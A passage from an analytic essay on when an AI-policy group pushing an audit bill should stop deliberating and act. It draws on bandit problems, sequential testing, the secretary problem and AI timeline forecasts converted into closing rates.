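All of these dates assume that somebody knows the learning rate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, looks at what happens if a regulator has to set rules for an AI lab without knowing how productive safety research is. The lab can stop improving its models for a while and give the freed computing power to safety research. If the resulting knowledge keeps its value, an extra month of pause lowers the total risk when

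mA > w

where m is the protection gained in a month of research, A is all the risk still ahead, and w is the risk from keeping the current model in use for that month.

In this model, it is best either not to pause or to pause for as long as the deadline allows. Research lowers the risk during the pause and the risk after it in the same proportion, so if the first month is worthwhile, the next one is too. For the audit group, the best stopping date falls between these extremes because the group's possible gain shrinks as it learns, while λ does not shrink.

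In Gan's main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. That figure, like most of the inputs, is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Pausing at the start for 12 months of safety research lowers the risk to 15 per cent. A later pause is better only if research becomes more productive as the models improve and early knowledge also loses much of its value. If productivity triples and half of the early knowledge fades, the best time to begin the pause is just after month nine. Even then, waiting lowers the risk only from 30 per cent to 27.

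Not knowing how productive safety research is does far more damage. One of the rules Gan tests slows the lab whenever the monthly risk reaches a fixed limit, in a scenario where a rival catches up after 12 months of delay. The rule delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as the scenario assumes, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development by reserving computing power for customers and safety raises the risk of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because people use dangerous models for longer. Gan proposes promising only what would hold at the lowest productivity that the regulator can't rule out.

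For the audit group, the equivalent would be to plan around the slowest plausible half-life. That may be too strict. With a two-year window and a = 0.4, a group that can't tell a half-life of six months from one of three years would have to act at once, even though it might gain a good deal from nine months of work. It can do better by starting the work and tracking its progress. A six-month half-life closes about 11 per cent of the gap in the first month and a three-year half-life only 2 per cent. The group is unlikely to notice that difference without measuring it, so it could list its open questions on the first day and count how many it has answered by the end of the second month.

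A group can also check its estimate by repeating the calculation later. If the first answer was ten months and the group has learned as fast as it expected, the answer three months later should be seven months. If it is still ten, the group has learned nothing in the meantime, and the half-life it started with was too short.

### When learning comes in jumps

Strategic research usually improves a decision all at once after months of no change, as when a lawyer finds the clause that settles the matter, rather than a little each week. One reason is that a study too unreliable to change the group's choice has no value, as in the previous section, so V stays flat while the evidence is that weak. A group that looks only at next week's gain will stop during the flat stretch, even if the whole investigation would be well worth doing. It has to compare complete investigations with acting now, as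 it did with the year-long study.

If the value of the choice rises in jumps, the group also does better to act when a decisive finding arrives than to fix a date in advance. Suppose one such finding would raise the value from 0.4 to 1, and it has an even chance of turning up within a year. Averaged over the possible arrival times, the value follows the same smooth curve used above. With a two-year median window, a group that fixes its date in advance should therefore choose ten months. It would get 0.50 on average, compared with 0.67 for a group that keeps looking and acts on the day the finding arrives.

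If we take the example literally, the second group should never give up, because until it finds something its position is the same as on the first day. But a real group can't be sure there is anything to find, and each month without a finding makes that less likely. If the group starts with a 50% chance that a decisive finding exists, and a year without one lowers that to one in three, the chance of a discovery no longer makes up for the risk that the window closes. The group should then act on what it knows.

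Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence. In one version of his model, the developers don't know how dangerous their system is, and they consider seven risk levels, from 1 to 99 per cent, equally likely. They run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests can identify a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They still improve the expected result, because the developers can launch early after repeated passes and wait after failures. In this version, the best plan is to decide when to launch based on the test results, which works better than fixing any date in advance.

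### When new arguments keep reversing the answer

A more serious objection to smooth learning is that new arguments in AI strategy may reverse a conclusion instead of refining it. In the talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) compared this to a hiker who keeps adjusting her course by compass and then notices that the magnet has come loose, which makes all her adjustments worthless. He called an idea that overturns a plan in this way a *crucial consideration*, and a series of them pointing in alternating directions a *deliberation ladder*.

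One of his ladders concerns whether to fund nanotechnology. It promises medicine and clean energy, so we should fund it. But it could also produce terrible weapons, so we shouldn't. If responsible people stay out, however, irresponsible ones will build it, which is a reason to fund it after all. But if the responsible people are already ahead, more money only leaves less time to prepare. Bostrom continued for several more steps and saw no reason to think he had reached the end. The earlier arguments about the cost of audits, the exemption for small companies and the choice of auditors form a similar ladder for the audit bill.

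A simple calculation shows how little a group may learn from climbing such a ladder. Suppose every new argument reverses the conclusion, and after each one there is a 1 in 10 chance that no more exist. The current conclusion is right if an even number of reversals remain, which has a probability of 1/(2 − 0.1), or about 53 per cent. This probability is the same after the twentieth argument as after the first, so a group that has worked through twenty may feel much wiser but is no more likely to be right.

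A group can become more confident in its conclusion by searching hard for new arguments and finding none that reverse it. If a month's search has an even chance of finding the next such argument when there is one, three months without a reversal raise the probability that the group is right from 53 to 72 per cent. The group should therefore count time from its last reversal, and might decide once three months have passed without another. It also needs a final date, because reversals could otherwise keep restarting the count until it is too late to act.

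Bostrom advised his audience to avoid irrevocable steps, to invest in more analysis, and to change their estimates less than a striking new argument seems to demand, since another may follow. This last piece of advice affects both a and b. If the group's present choice is worth less than it looks, a falls, which lengthens t*. If the top of the ladder is out of reach, b also falls, which shortens t*. If both fall in the same proportion, t* doesn't change. So the possibility of reversals is not, in general, a reason to deliberate longer.

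Ladders may also be less common for the audit group than for Bostrom's audience. He thought they were most likely to appear when people try to judge an action by its effect on the whole long-run future, about which they get almost no feedback. Chess players can't follow every line to the end of the game, so they look some moves ahead and then judge the position by rough signs such as material and king safety. The group can similarly follow the consequences of its bill as far as the first audits, then ask whether people outside the companies would know more about what the companies are doing than they do today.

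## How a shorter horizon lowers the value of exploring

The stopping date in the last section applied to a single bill. What the audit group learns about one bill may also help with the next, so the value of learning depends on the group's horizon. Statisticians study this dependence through *bandit problems*, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to decide which to play, but coins spent learning about a bad machine can't be used on a good one.

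*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the two-armed bandit problem to a 1933 paper by the biostatistician William Thompson, who wanted researchers to be guided by early results, even if they had only a few. Allied analysts worked on the problem without success during the Second World War, and according to the statistician Peter Whittle, it took so much of their energy that somebody suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

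### A bandit with four rounds left

Suppose the audit group works on one bill per legislative session and uses one tactic each time. Its familiar tactic, private briefings for committee staff, succeeds 60 per cent of the time. It has never run a public campaign and considers every success rate for campaigns from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely (a *uniform prior*). It therefore gives its first campaign a 50 per cent chance of success. After s successes in n campaigns, its estimate for the next one is (s + 1)/(n + 2), so one success raises the estimate to two-thirds and one failure lowers it to one-third.

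If only the next session counted, the group would stay with briefings. A campaign can be worth trying only because the group can repeat it if it works. To find out whether the chance to repeat it justifies trying it, we work back from the last session to the first, a method called *backward induction*.

With three sessions left, a group that starts with a campaign expects 0.5 successes from it. What follows depends on the result:

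- If the campaign fails, the group returns to briefings for two sessions and expects 1.2 successes.
- If it works, the group runs another, which has a two-thirds chance of success. In the last session it campaigns again if the second one worked (a 75 per cent chance of success) and otherwise returns to briefings (60 per cent). It expects 0.667 + ⅔ × 0.75 + ⅓ × 0.6 = 1.367 successes.

The two results are equally likely, so the plan yields 0.5 + ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 1.367 = 1.783 successes on average. Three sessions of briefings yield 1.8, so the group shouldn't try the campaign.

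With four sessions left, a failed campaign leaves three sessions of briefings, worth 1.8. After a successful campaign, the remaining three sessions are worth 2.067 by the same method. Starting with a campaign is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.9 + 1.033 = 2.433, compared with 2.4 for briefings alone. This makes the campaign slightly better than briefings, whereas it was slightly worse with three sessions left.

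| Sessions left | Briefings only | Campaign first | Try the campaign if briefings succeed less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.133 | 56% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.783 | 59% |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.433 | 62% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.087 | 64% |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.369 | 70% |

The four-session threshold depends on how often briefings work. If they worked 50 per cent of the time, the group would lose nothing by trying a campaign even in the last session, and if they worked 70 per cent of the time, ten sessions would be very slightly too few to justify trying one. The gains and losses near the threshold are tiny, so a group with three or four sessions left needn't spend long on the choice.

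A group with a longer horizon should also tolerate more failure. Suppose the first campaign works and the second fails. A group that began with four sessions should go back to briefings, but one that began with ten should try a third campaign. Doctors who test treatments for a rare disease also face a short horizon, because few patients remain who could benefit from what they learn. Jacko notes that rare diseases were an early motivation for bandit designs, and that a growing number of cancer trials use these designs.

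### The general result and the Gittins index

The last column of the table gives the *index* of the untried option, which is the success rate a known alternative would need to be equally attractive. For problems with one known and one unknown option, Bradt and colleagues proved in 1956 that the best strategy is to use the unknown option while its index is above the known option's success rate, then switch to the known option for good. Lattimore (2015) explains in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* that the index depends only on what the player has seen so far and the number of rounds left. As the end approaches, the index falls towards the option's plain average, which is 50 per cent for the untried campaign.

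The difference between the index and the average is a bonus for what the player might still learn. Lattimore works out its size for options whose results vary around an unknown average in a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of the player's belief about that average and m the number of rounds left, the bonus is at most

σ√(2 ln[m/(ln m)^1.5])

when m is more than a handful. With 10,000 rounds left, this limit is 3.4 standard deviations. With 100 rounds it is 2.2, with 10 it is 1.5, and in the last round the bonus is zero. Losing the first 9,900 rounds therefore lowers the limit by less than losing the final 100. Somebody who revises a very long horizon down to a merely long one has little reason to explore less, but the same revision matters a great deal when few rounds are left.

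With several unknown options the problem gets much harder, because the player has to consider every possible sequence of trials. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) describes the exact solution as intractable in most cases, although Jacko shows that computers can solve much larger two-option problems than researchers commonly believe. In the 1970s John Gittins proved that a player who values each round at a fixed fraction γ of the one before can play optimally by calculating an index for each option separately and always choosing the highest. This *Gittins index* is strictly optimal in general only under that kind of discounting, but it is a good approximation when the number of rounds is fixed. *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* (2017) found that in most of the clinical trials it simulated, a Gittins index with a suitable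 γ did almost exactly as well as an index designed for a fixed number of patients.

The discount factor γ acts as the horizon. A γ of 0.75 values the next round at 75 per cent of this one, which is equivalent to a 25 per cent chance that the game ends after each round, so four rounds remain on average. At this discount, Gittins's table, which *Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces in part, gives an untried option an index of 0.621. This is close to the 0.616 that the table above gives for exactly four rounds. If the closing rate is 5 per cent a month, γ is 0.95 and the average horizon is 20 months.

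*A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that, for options with bell-curve payoffs, the index approaches the γ-quantile of the player's belief when she is very patient. At a γ of 0.99, she treats each option as if its true average were at the 99th percentile of what she thinks possible. Less patient players should be less optimistic than this rule suggests. At a γ of 0.75 under the uniform prior, for example, the rule gives 0.75, well above the Gittins index of 0.621.

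The value of exploring falls over time with a fixed number of rounds, but not with a constant discount. The four-session group has fewer sessions left after each one, so its index for an untried option falls each time. Under a constant discount, a player who is still in the game after a year can expect as much remaining time as she could on the first day, so she has just as much reason to explore. People whose estimate of when transformative AI will arrive moves a year later every year are in the same position, whereas people who expect it by a particular date should explore less as that date approaches.

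### How much evidence to demand before a deadline

Bandit theory deals with which option to try next, while *sequential testing*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, deals with how much evidence to collect before choosing. Suppose an investigator wants to know which of two hypotheses is true. After each observation, she updates her probability for the first hypothesis. She accepts the first if that probability rises above an upper threshold, accepts the second if it falls below a lower one, and otherwise keeps observing. If there is no deadline and each observation costs the same, both thresholds stay fixed, because she faces the same choice between stopping and continuing at a given probability, no matter when she reaches it.

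Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, added a deadline whose timing is uncertain and proved that the upper threshold should then never rise and the lower one never fall. At the last moment before a fixed deadline, the investigator should give whichever answer is more likely, even if it is only 51 per cent likely, because she can't learn anything more. One step earlier, she should wait only if she is close enough to 50 per cent that the chance of another observation changing her answer justifies the delay. The range of beliefs in which she should keep observing narrows as the deadline approaches.

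In the simulations, the deadline came after 40 steps on average. When its timing was more uncertain, the thresholds began to converge sooner because the deadline might come early. Raising the penalty for missing the deadline had a surprisingly small effect. The thresholds shifted earlier roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the penalty, so making it 500 times larger brings decisions forward by far less than a factor of 500.

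The proof requires that missing the deadline be at least as bad as guessing, and that the risk of the deadline arriving in the next step never fall over time. A constant risk meets the second condition, but it lowers the standard of evidence without making it fall further over time. Frazier and Yu's further claim that the thresholds eventually meet holds if the deadline becomes ever more imminent, but fails if the risk is low and constant.

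The first condition doesn't fit the audit group very well, because the group loses nothing by missing the vote if the right answer is to stay out. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) studies a closer problem. An employer interviews a candidate who may be good or bad, and can hire the candidate at any time until somebody else does. Just before the final date, the employer should hire if the expected result is better than not hiring. For the audit group, this means the chance of doing good must be above the 44 per cent worked out earlier.

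Before that date, however, the required probability doesn't always fall. In several of the examples that Campbell and colleagues calculated, it rises for most of the period and drops steeply near the end. This is consistent with the earlier result because the rising probability is based on the interview alone. It leaves out the fact that good candidates in these examples find other jobs sooner, so a candidate who is still available is less likely to be good. Another result in the paper implies that, once the employer takes this into account, the required probability never rises in these examples. The audit group may have a similar clue. If strong bills find backers quickly, a legislator who is still looking for a backer after six months probably has a weaker bill, and the group should lower its estimate before comparing it with the required probability.

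All of this assumes that the group weighs a wrong decision against a missed one. Scientists often keep the risk of a false alarm below a fixed limit instead, such as 5 per cent. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) examines such tests when they have a hard deadline and an early verdict is worth no more than a late one. The best test can then give its verdict only at the deadline, and with bell-curve data it always does. If a group limits its risk of backing a useless law to 5 per cent, whatever the date, the approaching vote doesn't justify acting on weaker evidence.

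### When one more study is worthless but two are not

A short horizon can also end research at once. Suppose the group has to support or oppose a bill and has no idea which is right. The right choice scores +1 and the wrong choice −1. Each study the group commissions has a 70 per cent chance of pointing to the right answer, independently of the others, and the group follows the majority.

| Studies | Chance of a right choice | Value of the choice |
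|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.568 |
| 4 | 78.4% | 0.568 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.674 |

The second study doesn't raise the expected value of the group's choice. If it agrees with the first, the group does what it was already going to do. If it disagrees, the group is back at even odds, and either choice is worth zero on average. Both studies are right 49 per cent of the time and both are wrong 9 per cent of the time, so the expected value is 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40, the same as after one study. A third study is useful because it can break a tie.

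Suppose each study takes four months and the group has finished one. If the vote is nine months away, the group has time for two more, which would raise the value of its choice from 0.40 to 0.568. If the vote is six months away, the group has time for only one more, which would not raise the value at all, so it should decide now. Holding the vote three months earlier therefore eliminates eight months of research. With a smooth learning curve, like the one behind the stopping date t*, the earlier vote would only have shortened the research.

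With nine months left, the group should begin the second study but plan the third only as a tiebreaker. It will need the third 42 per cent of the time, so it should expect to commission an average of 1.42 more studies. These are worth doing if the loss from each is less than about 0.12 on the same scale. If the window could also close early, the group should still continue if the risk of this happening during each study is below 24 per cent.

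This example fits the pattern that Frazier and Yu found just before a deadline. When a group has time for only one more such study, that study has value only if the group's belief is between 30 and 70 per cent, and a group that has already done one study is exactly at the edge of that range. The usual mistake would be to judge the second study by how much it changes the group's confidence. A second study that agrees with the first raises confidence from 70 to 84 per cent, which might please the group very much, but it doesn't change the decision.

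The result depends on the studies being equally good. If the group can get a second study that is right 80 per cent of the time, it should follow that one whenever the two disagree, and the value rises from 0.40 to 0.60. If the group has time for only one more study, it should look for one strong enough to overturn its present view, such as an opinion from a lawyer who has worked on audit rules, and stop if it can only repeat the kind of study it has already done.

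### The secretary problem and the 37 per cent rule

The best-known rule about when to stop exploring comes from the *secretary problem*. An employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order. After each interview she knows only how the applicant compares with the earlier ones, and she must immediately hire or permanently reject that applicant. She succeeds only if she hires the best of them all. Her best strategy is to reject the first 37 per cent and then hire the first applicant who is better than all the earlier ones.

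Suppose she automatically rejects the first fraction x of a long line of applicants. If the best applicant appears at a later point t, she hires that person only if the best of everybody before t was among those she automatically rejected. The chance of that is x/t. Adding this up over all points t from x to 1 gives a probability of x ln(1/x) that she hires the best applicant. This probability is highest when x is 1/e, or about 0.37, and it is then also about 37 per cent.

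A software engineer who had moved into AI safety research applied the rule in an online comment. With a median of 15 years until AI that could kill everyone, the commenter allowed five to six years for exploring before attacking the hard problems directly, since 15/e is about 5.5. The comment also noted that the result depends on when the exploration began. If it began with the commenter's earlier work as an engineer, four of 19 years had already passed and about three years of exploring were left. If it began with a computer science degree, eight of 23 years had passed and about six months were left.

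The assumptions behind the rule fit this case poorly, because a researcher who tries one field and then another can usually go back to the first. If she can always go back, she doesn't risk losing the best option by exploring further, and the exploration takes only time.

The rule also treats the second-best option as worthless, though most people would be content with a very good research direction. Suppose instead that the employer's payoff is the value of the applicant she hires, and that applicants' values are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum. She should then automatically reject only the first several applicants, about the square root of the total. With 100 applicants, that is about ten, compared with 37 under the original rule.

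The employer knows how many applicants will come, but the commenter has only a median estimate of when the end will come, with an even chance that it comes before year 15. It might come in year four, before the commenter has committed to anything. One version of the rule works for an unknown number of applicants, but the employer still needs to know how their arrivals are spread over time and when the last one could appear.

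Finally, the employer in the secretary problem gets the same prize whenever she hires, whereas a researcher who chooses a direction in year six has nine years left to work on it, and one who chooses in year two has 13. If we keep all the other assumptions but make the prize proportional to the time left, the best fraction to reject falls from 37 to about 20 per cent, and the commenter would explore for three years. Most of these corrections favour less exploration, but none justifies replacing 37 per cent with another universal number. As the bandit table suggests, the right amount of exploration depends on how good the familiar option is, and the secretary problem has no familiar option.

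### Where deliberation differs from playing a bandit

A bandit player earns rewards while exploring, but a group that is deliberating earns nothing until it chooses. In the first example, a campaign had a 50 per cent chance of success, so trying it instead of a briefing gave up only a tenth of a success in that session. Suppose instead that the group could learn about campaigns only by spending a session watching someone else run one, and then had to stay with one tactic. Watching would raise its expected success rate in later sessions from 60 to 63.3 per cent, but would use up a whole session. The group would need at least 20 sessions to come out ahead, instead of four.

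*Best-arm identification* problems, in which only the final choice matters, describe strategy research better than the classic bandit does. For a small group with a short horizon, the comparison favours learning by doing. If the group can test a tactic on a real bill, and failure would do no lasting harm, it gives up much less to get the information than it would by running a study. This doesn't apply to steps that are hard to undo, because the group, unlike a bandit player, can't always return to the option it knows.

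The other difference favours exploring, because a group can publish what it finds, while what a bandit player learns is of no use after her horizon ends. The group with three sessions left would lose 0.017 successes by trying a campaign first. If it reports the result to a second group with the same options and three sessions of its own, the second group gains 0.133 successes, eight times as much as the first group lost. Even with only one session left, the second group would gain 0.033.

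However, each group would rather wait for the other's result than run the campaign first. A grant-maker who funds both could solve this by paying one of them to go first. The relevant horizon is then the total number of decisions still facing everyone who reads the result, provided the second group's legislature and opponents are similar enough to the first's for the lesson to apply.

Short timelines weaken this argument but don't remove it. When one state's legislative session ends, groups in other states can still use what was learned there. The arrival of transformative AI may end every group's chance to act at the same time, in which case a result published shortly beforehand could improve few decisions.

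## Estimating when the chance to act ends

So far the audit group has used an invented closing rate of 5 per cent a month. To estimate the real rate, it has to start from published forecasts. These usually give either the chance that an event will happen by a certain year or the year by which it has an even chance of happening. The group can convert either figure into a closing rate.

### From a forecast to a rate

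If a forecaster gives a probability P that the closing event will happen within T years, the chance that the window is still open by then, e^(−λT), must equal 1 − P. At a constant closing rate, therefore,

λ = −ln(1 − P) / T

A one in five chance within five years corresponds to a rate of 0.223/5, or about 4.5 per cent a year. If the median is M years away, the formula simplifies to 0.693/M, so a median four years away gives a rate of about 17 per cent a year.

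The closing rate differs from the chance that the window closes within a year. A rate of 17 per cent a year gives the window a 16 per cent chance of closing in the first year, and a rate of 92 per cent gives it a 60 per cent chance.

The group also has to know exactly when the forecast period ends. In late November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent. The new figure works out to a rate of about 97 per cent a year if "by 2028" means before 2028 begins, or about 50 per cent a year if it includes the whole of 2028.

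### Forecasts from 2026

The shortest of the recent forecasts is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind most of Gan's inputs. The group expects a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The end of 2027 was about 1.14 years away, so the second forecast converts to a rate of between 38 and 92 per cent a year, a range that includes the audit group's invented rate of 60 per cent.

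Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date. In April and May, the institute surveyed AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25 per cent, by 2050 at 50 per cent and by 2065 at 75 per cent. Multiplying these by 80 per cent gives overall chances of 20, 40 and 60 per cent, or about 2 per cent a year in each case. This is approximate, because medians don't multiply exactly.

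Forecasts on Metaculus fall between the two. Longterm Wiki's copy of the Metaculus page from March 2026 shows an estimate of September 2032 for the first general AI system. If that date is the median, it implies a rate of about 11 per cent a year.

The AI Futures Project's rate is about 20 to 40 times the institute's. Different definitions can't explain most of this gap, because the institute's definition requires less capability, though its conditions on price, sale and agreement could add some delay.

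### How far to trust them

The main new evidence behind the November forecast is a report by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion.

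Even if METR's findings are right, they may not justify a forecast of superintelligence in 2027. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely endorses the findings but points out that they concern the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from other fields before it could outperform experts there, and METR's report contains no evidence about how long that would take. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI completes in real work are much shorter than benchmark-based forecasts suggest. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the move towards shorter timelines but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

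The institute's 2 per cent is probably too low, however. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In the institute's own survey, for example, the experts' median forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. Such errors about the next few months are a reason to give the experts' date less weight, though they don't prove that the experts are wrong about 2050.

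If the group can't decide between forecasts, it should expect its closing rate to change. Suppose it gives equal weight to a rate of 2 per cent a year and one of 60 per cent. Its rate today is the average, 31 per cent. If a year passes and transformative AI hasn't arrived, the higher rate looks less likely, and the average falls to about 23 per cent. If it still hasn't arrived after three years, the average is about 11 per cent.

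A single forecaster's rate can also vary with the date. Ord's essay for Forethought breaks down an earlier forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's director, by American presidential term. The forecast gave transformative AI a 28 per cent chance of arriving in the current term, 35 per cent in the next and 13 per cent in the one after. Assuming it hasn't arrived before each term begins, the rates are about 12, 17 and 11 per cent a year.

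New evidence can change the rate much faster. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, which raised the rate from about 18 to 31 per cent a year in three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Kokotajlo then saw an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, or about 29 per cent a year. By November he thought it likely in 2027, which implies more than 60 per cent a year. A stopping date calculated in August would therefore have been out of date by November.

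### Choosing the event that closes the window

The audit group needs the date after which its law would no longer make a difference, and none of these forecasts is about audit laws. As thezvi notes, people who discuss timelines may mean the time until a system with certain abilities exists, until it changes the physical world, until it takes over AI research, or until a point of no return after which human decisions can't change the outcome. If AI systems start designing their successors with little human involvement, outside auditors may become unable to keep up long before AI outperforms experts in every field. In that case, the group should use the forecast for the superhuman AI researcher.

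The estimate also depends on whether the forecast assumes that nobody slows development. Suppose the group sees a 50 per cent chance of arrival before 2028 without a slowdown, and a 25 per cent chance of a slowdown that would delay arrival beyond that date. The overall chance of arrival before 2028 is then 37.5 per cent, and the rate falls from 61 to 41 per cent a year.

### Adding other causes

The chance to act can end for reasons other than the arrival of transformative AI. An election may remove the bill's sponsor, or the legislature may pass a weaker law and consider the subject finished. A company or agency may also become too powerful for a state law to constrain.

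Industry practice may also settle the question. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has promised six METR staff members "employee-like" access, while outside evaluators in general still depend on what company policies allow. If legislators come to see such voluntary arrangements as the normal way to audit, the group may have much more trouble getting them to require anything stricter.

The window stays open only if none of these things closes it. If the causes are independent, the chances of surviving each one multiply:

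e^(−λ₁T) × e^(−λ₂T) = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂)T)

The closing rates therefore add. A political window with a two-year median has a closing rate of 35 per cent a year, twice the rate for an AI forecast with a four-year median. The combined rate is 52 per cent a year, which gives a median window of 16 months.

The next table shows how this changes the stopping date for a group whose learning half-life is one year and whose present choice is worth 40 per cent as much as a fully informed one.

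| AI forecast | AI closing rate per year | Investigate for, counting AI only | Investigate for, adding the political window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2% | over 4 years | 9.5 months |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | 11% | 26 months | 7 months |
| Median four years away | 17% | 19 months | 6 months |
| AI Futures Project, 35% before 2028 | 38% | 9 months | 3 months |
| AI Futures Project, 65% before 2028 | 92% | 1 month | 0 months |

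If AI timelines alone set the deadline, someone who accepts the institute's forecast should investigate almost three years longer than someone with a four-year median. Including the political window reduces that difference to less than four months. A group with a bill before the legislature may therefore learn more about its deadline from an hour with a lobbyist than from another study of AI timelines, unless the group takes the November forecast seriously.

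The sum is only a rough estimate, however, because the causes aren't really independent. For example, a frightening advance in AI could bring transformative AI closer and also make legislators more eager to pass an audit law.

The risk from an election doesn't fit a constant rate, because the election's date is known. If the election has a 30 per cent chance of ending the bill's prospects, deciding just after it is worth 30 per cent less than making the same decision just before. Continuing to study until after the election makes sense only if the extra work would raise the value of the choice by more than 43 per cent, since 1/0.7 is about 1.43.

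### Lead time

How the law's lead time affects the stopping date depends on how the window closes.

If the deadline is fixed, the group should stop deliberating one lead time before it. If it needs the first audits by the end of 2028 and the lead time is 20 months, it has to commit by the end of April 2027.

With a constant closing rate, lead time makes the action less valuable but doesn't change the stopping date. If L is the lead time, a plan to commit at time t is worth

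V(t)e^(−λ(t + L)) = e^(−λL) × V(t)e^(−λt)

The factor e^(−λL) is the same for every t, so the date that was best without a lead time is still best.

For the audit bill, the political rate applies only until the vote, but the AI rate applies until the first audits. If those begin two years after the endorsement, the law keeps 96 per cent of its value at the institute's rate and 71 per cent with a four-year median. At the AI Futures Project's rates, it keeps between 16 and 47 per cent. The harm from a bad law shrinks in the same proportion, except for immediate harm, such as damage to the group's reputation.

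A long lead time is therefore a reason to consider a different action rather than to hurry this one. At the highest of these rates, a pilot audit with a three-month lead time would keep 79 per cent of its value, and would be a better choice than the law even if its initial value were only a quarter of the law's.

With a rising closing rate, lead time does bring the stopping date forward. The group should now stop when

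V′(t) / V(t) = λ(t + L)

because what matters is the risk at the time the action takes effect. Suppose the rate starts at 20 per cent a year and rises by 20 percentage points each year. The group in the table should then investigate for about ten months if its action works immediately, six months if the lead time is a year, and less than four if it is two years.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The chance to act can also end gradually, as a technology becomes harder to change. The British technology scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they don't know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gives the example of a British royal commission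 that, in the early days of the motor car, thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

The stopping formula can include this gradual loss. If the group's influence over auditing falls by a steady 10 per cent a year as companies settle into their own methods, this has the same effect on the stopping date as adding 10 percentage points to the closing rate. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies and policies that they could easily correct after a mistake, rather than simply to act early. That is also why the option to repeal the audit law made such a difference earlier.

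*Collingridge's Dilemma and Technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. For example, developers have purposes from the beginning, and other people can examine them before any effects appear. Before any disaster happens, the audit group can ask why a company wants to choose its own auditor.

In *Ethics from Within*, Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek (2019) studied online discussions of Google Glass, glasses with a camera and display, and found that the device was already changing people's ideas about privacy. By the time people know more about a technology's effects, they may therefore judge those effects by different standards. If they get used to companies auditing themselves, for example, they may no longer see anything wrong with the practice.

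Late control can sometimes work. Governments removed lead from petrol after it had been standard for decades, although it had harmed many people by then. Waiting also doesn't always bring knowledge. Anthropic's redactions show that a company can have evidence about its technology that the people trying to regulate it can't see, and more time won't help them unless somebody gets access.

### When a window reopens

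All these calculations assume that a closed window never reopens. That may be true if transformative AI closes it, but political windows can reopen. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which describes three largely separate streams: problems that get officials' attention, proposals that specialists develop, and political conditions such as the public mood or a new administration. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to bring the three together. It may close because officials think they have dealt with the problem or fail to agree, or because the people involved change.

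Some chances to act arise without warning after a crisis, while others come with scheduled events, such as a budget or the renewal of a programme. The three-year expiry clause the group could ask for would also bring legislators back to the subject on a known date.

The chance of reopening lowers the effective closing rate. Let r be the share of its choice's value that the group expects to recover later if the window closes today. It then loses only the remaining share, 1 − r, and should stop when

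V′(t) / V(t) = λ(1 − r)

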